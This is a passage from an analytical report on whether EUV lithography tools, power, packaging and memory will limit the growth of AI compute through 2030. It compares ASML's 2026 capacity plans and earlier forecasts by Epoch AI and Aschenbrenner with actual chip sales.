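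China is already following this route. All of its 7-nanometre capacity relies on DUV tools from ASML, and Huawei has joined two processors in one package to make up for the older process. Patel expects China to make its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". He thinks China will also have working EUV tools by then but will not be able to make many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV tool to mass production.

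Chinese factories could therefore add AI chips that Patel's ceiling leaves out, but they are unlikely to add many EUV exposures before 2030.

### ASML's plans in July and October 2026

ASML raised its plans during 2026. In April it expected to deliver at least 60 standard EUV tools that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July ASML (2026) announced capacity for about 65 tools in 2026 and 30% more, or about 85, in 2027. It was also investigating another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. These figures exclude high-NA tools.

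Patel had said in March that even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML to only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. ASML was now considering reaching that level two years sooner. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company could reach 110 a year by making better use of its existing clean rooms.

Customers had already ordered nearly all of the EUV tools due by the end of 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. ASML's capacity plan also allowed for Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas. Fouquet told analysts in July that capacity was enough to meet demand, though demand was still changing.

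Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML no longer expected its planned supply to meet demand fully in 2027 or 2028. The company was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

If the forecast is right, lithography tools could become scarce a year or more before Patel expected. But Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that the predicted shortfall is based on customers' forecasts, which can change before ASML delivers the machines. Chipmakers also need finished clean rooms for the tools. If construction runs late, as it did in Arizona, they would have to delay installing some of the tools they are asking for.

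The table repeats Patel's calculation with ASML's figures, again starting from 275 tools and assigning all of them to AI. The deliveries for 2029 and 2030 are assumptions. The third row is also an assumption, because ASML did not say how far it might exceed 110.

| Deliveries of standard EUV tools | Tools at end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year at 75 wafers an hour | Gigawatts a year at 100 wafers an hour |
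|---|---|---|---|
| Patel: 70 in 2026, rising to 100 in 2030 | 705 | 200 | 270 |
| ASML's July plan, then 110 a year | 755 | 215 | 290 |
| 65, 85, then 130 a year from 2028 | 815 | 235 | 310 |
| ASML's July plan, then 30% growth a year | 865 | 245 | 330 |

ASML's faster expansion raises the ceiling by 7–23%. The effect is modest because most of the tools in use in 2030 will be ones that chipmakers already had or were due to receive anyway. If only tools delivered by the end of 2029 count, all four cases at 75 wafers an hour fall between about 170 and 200 gigawatts.

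Patel expected 150 deliveries in 2026 and 2027 together, and ASML's plan also adds up to 150, so the revision doesn't change the total for those years. A forecast of the number of tools in use at the end of 2027 is therefore fairly firm. The main uncertainty is whether ASML and its suppliers can keep to the schedule.

Forecasts of deliveries after 2028 are much less reliable, because ASML's plans have partly followed its customers' orders. Dassen described the 85 tools planned for 2027 as a balance between what customers wanted and what the supply chain had been asked to provide. Any ceiling derived from such a plan, including Patel's, partly reflects the demand suppliers expect and can rise when they expect more. ASML has begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven. Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026) reports that the first phase should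 be ready in 2029. That would leave little time to increase the number of tools working in 2030.

The other assumptions produce a much wider range of estimates. If AI uses two-thirds of Patel's 700 tools and memory per gigawatt doubles, the world could make only about 100 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030. If AI uses all the tools, the tools run faster and ASML's deliveries grow by 30% a year, it could make about 330 gigawatts. Both figures are well above the roughly 28 gigawatts of 2026, so EUV tools are more likely to slow the growth of AI compute by 2030 than to stop it.

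## Forecasts of AI compute bottlenecks since 2023, checked against actual growth

Nobody can check Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts a year until about 2030, but forecasts from 2024 can already be checked. According to two of the best known, electricity would limit AI compute before chips did. Since then, packaging and memory have run short and some chips have sat idle for lack of electricity, yet the amount of compute sold each year has more than doubled.

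### Epoch AI's ceilings for power and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, which would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and the study concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible.

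| Possible limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, judged by the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

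Epoch AI's power estimate began with American data-centre capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15% growth a year, this would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, into one training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts.

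The study assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. After allowing for competition between labs and for the chips that serve users, its middle estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The study therefore ranked power as the first limit. But this ranking depended on a cautious assumption that nobody would add more power than utilities and analysts forecast. According to the study, power might also be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and could add 100 gigawatts with three to five years' notice. Patel later made much the same argument.

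The power forecast soon proved too low. It had American AI capacity growing from 3 to 30 gigawatts in six years, or 47% a year, which gives about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chips that would draw over 10 gigawatts on their own, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72%. These figures imply about 15 gigawatts in the United States, or 11 if a quarter of the chips were not yet running.

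Packaging also grew faster than planned. TSMC expected 33,000–35,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 60% annual growth after that, which implied 53,000–56,000 a month at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 65,000–75,000.

The study's forecast for processor wafers was too optimistic. It did not identify wafers as the future main limit, and it assumed that AI chips would use about 20% of advanced wafers. According to Epoch AI, the four large designers used only about 11% in 2024 and 2025, so they had room to use more until the move to the 3-nanometre process.

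The forecast for training runs is harder to check. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. Developers have disclosed little about newer models, so outsiders can't tell whether training runs are still growing that fast.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for power

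Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called power "probably the single biggest constraint" in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He gave rough figures for every second year up to 2030.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold in 2024 | 5–10 million H100-equivalents | 5.3 million |
| AI chips sold in 2026 | tens of millions | about 35 million at recent growth rates |
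| Largest cluster, about 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | about 700,000 and 1.1 GW by mid-2026 |
| AI investment, about 2026 | $500 billion a year | approaching $1 trillion a year |
| AI's power use as a share of US electricity production, about 2026 | 5% | about 4% at the start of 2026, if all chips ran constantly |

His numbers have held up well, but his ranking of the inputs has not. He thought chips would be a smaller constraint than power because AI was using less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. He named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main near-term limits on chip output, but called them comparatively easy to expand. That was right for packaging but has so far been wrong for memory.

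Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits Aschenbrenner's power forecast, noting that lead times for large turbines have reached six years and that his view became the industry consensus. Long lead times show that turbines are scarce, but not that power held back AI compute more than chips did. The first gigawatt-scale cluster was running in the year Aschenbrenner had projected.

Aschenbrenner did not expect power to stop the buildout either. He calculated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about $100 billion of gas power plants and about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. He thought the turbines would be harder to get than the gas, but that developers could build the plants in about two years, which is less than the current wait for a large turbine.

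His boldest forecast, which can't be checked yet, was that by 2030 AI worldwide would need as much electricity as the United States produced in 2024, or about 485 gigawatts of continuous power. If the world's yearly additions grew at a steady rate from 28 gigawatts in 2026 to Patel's ceiling of 200 in 2030, total capacity would be about 490 gigawatts, so chipmakers would have to reach that ceiling for his forecast to come true.

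### Later forecasts of a slowdown

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted slower growth because larger investments take longer to complete, an argument that does not depend on a shortage of any single input. A lab can rent chips almost immediately if it spends less than $30 million, or buy them in about six months if it spends up to $1 billion. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10–30 billion site with its own power plant takes two to three.

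The largest labs have not slowed much yet. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But Anthropic rents most of its compute, so other companies had begun building many of the data centres it uses well before it started renting them. The forecast could still prove right once labs have rented most of the available compute.

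The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, concluded that energy and chip constraints probably would not stop current growth before 2030. Nothing since has contradicted this, although the makers of memory and lithography tools expect shortages to last into 2028.

Whether the judgement holds may depend on what "current growth" means. The computing power added each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually. If additions rise from 28 to 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, and chips' work per watt keeps improving by 28% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024, the computing power added would grow about 2.1-fold a year. If AI gets only two-thirds of the EUV tools, it would grow about 1.9-fold. On those assumptions, chip supply would slow growth before 2030 but not come close to stopping it.

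### How much compute the world has added

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company revenue, prices and analysts' reports. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with the last quarter of 2025 taken from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold since 2022 | Growth in yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
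| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | about 4-fold (Nvidia only) |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 3.1-fold (Nvidia and Google) |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 21 | 2.7-fold (five designers) |
| 2026 | about 35 | about 56 | 2.5-fold (assumed) |

Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so the last column compares the same companies in both years. The 2026 row assumes that sales followed the recent trend. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold.

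These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of the 90% ranges for individual chips span about a factor of two. The estimates also measure rated speed, while a chip's useful output also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Capacity grew 4.6-fold in the latest year by one index of how well chips run AI agents, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

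### Growth during the shortages

Sales rose while packaging was scarcest, from 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 to 1.9 million in the fourth and 2.7 million in the first quarter of 2025. This growth of about 40% a quarter was well above the 26% that the longer trend implies.

Better chips explain most of this. Excluding the weaker H20, Nvidia sold only 28% more AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but their combined computing power tripled because the company had switched to its Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. Aschenbrenner described an early Blackwell chip as two H100s stapled together, so each one also needs more silicon and packaging. A shortage could therefore have held down the number of chips while total computing power rose quickly.

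Growth was slower after memory became the bottleneck. From the first quarter of 2025 to the fourth, sales rose by about 18% a quarter, enough to double in about a year. The slowdown is weak evidence that memory was the cause, since quarterly growth was uneven and the last figure comes from a different source. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but says they are not statistically significant. Those signs may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

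Some companies still grew quickly during the memory shortage. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together, they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

### What steady growth can hide

A shortage can reduce output even when a graph of actual sales shows smooth exponential growth. Suppose sales would have tripled each year after 2025 if memory had been plentiful, but grew 2.5-fold each year instead. Sales in 2027 would be 89 million H100-equivalents rather than 128 million, a loss of 30%.

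Growth in spending could also explain this growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to what Epoch AI measured. Spending plans may therefore have determined the growth rate for much of the period, although companies also plan their spending around the chips they expect to receive.

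Other evidence suggests that buyers wanted more compute than they could get, though it doesn't show which input was scarce. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Chips waiting for power would be better evidence, but they can't be identified from sales figures, which also include chips that haven't been switched on. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and about 12 million if it took two. A growing gap between chips delivered and chips running would indicate a shortage of powered buildings. The cloud company CoreWeave reported the opposite in 2025, when its installation time fell from about three months to weeks. Microsoft, however,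 had warned of chips it could not plug in.

Empty powered buildings would instead indicate a shortage of chips, but nobody publishes industry-wide figures on them. The most useful record would cover the same companies every month and show how many chips are in storage, how many are running, and how much powered space is empty.

Unfilled orders are easier to find but harder to interpret. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, saying in March 2025 that the company was turning customers away or scheduling them for later. Duplicate requests can inflate such a queue, so data on later cancellations would help in estimating the real shortage.

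### From a shortage to a cap

To argue that a present shortage will cap AI compute in some future year, a forecaster has to assume four things:

- **The input is needed.** Each unit of compute will still require about as much of it.
- **It cannot be replaced.** No other product or method can do the same job at an acceptable cost.
- **It cannot expand in time.** Suppliers can't add enough capacity before the year in question.
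- **It cannot be taken from other users.** AI companies already have most of the supply, or can't outbid the people who have the rest.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the cap has only a 41% chance. They are not really independent, because a shortage raises prices, and high prices encourage buyers to find substitutes, suppliers to expand and other users to sell. An input that has stayed scarce through several years of high prices is therefore a stronger candidate for a cap than one that has recently become scarce.

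The forecasts that missed went wrong in both directions.

| Forecast from 2024 | What happened | Where the reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: AI power capacity grows about 47% a year | American capacity was about twice the forecast path by the end of 2025 | Power supply for AI could expand in time |
| Aschenbrenner: power is the binding constraint on gigawatt-scale clusters | One was running by mid-2026 | Power supply could expand in time, and on-site generation could replace some grid power |
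| Epoch AI: processor wafers are unlikely to be the main limit | 3-nanometre wafers were scarce in 2026 | AI companies could no longer take enough wafers from other users |
| Aschenbrenner: memory is comparatively easy to expand | Makers expect shortages into 2028 or later | Memory supply could not expand in time |

Another possible explanation for the first row is that cloud companies gave AI some of the power they had planned for other services. Epoch AI had warned that they could do this, and the available figures don't separate reallocated power from new supply.

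AI has probably benefited more from taking inputs from other users than these forecasts allowed for. DRAM shipments barely grew in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the AI computing power added each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year. Most of the difference must have come from giving AI a larger share of the memory and from chips that do more work with each gigabyte.

The largest labs can also acquire existing compute from other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only about 20–30% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A limit on the world's supply would therefore not immediately limit how much compute the leading labs could use.

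This reserve is limited. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that putting American compute under one organisation would bring the growth of training runs forward by only about a year. Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, they can't keep increasing theirs fourfold a year unless total AI investment, which may already be $1 trillion in 2027, more than doubles annually.
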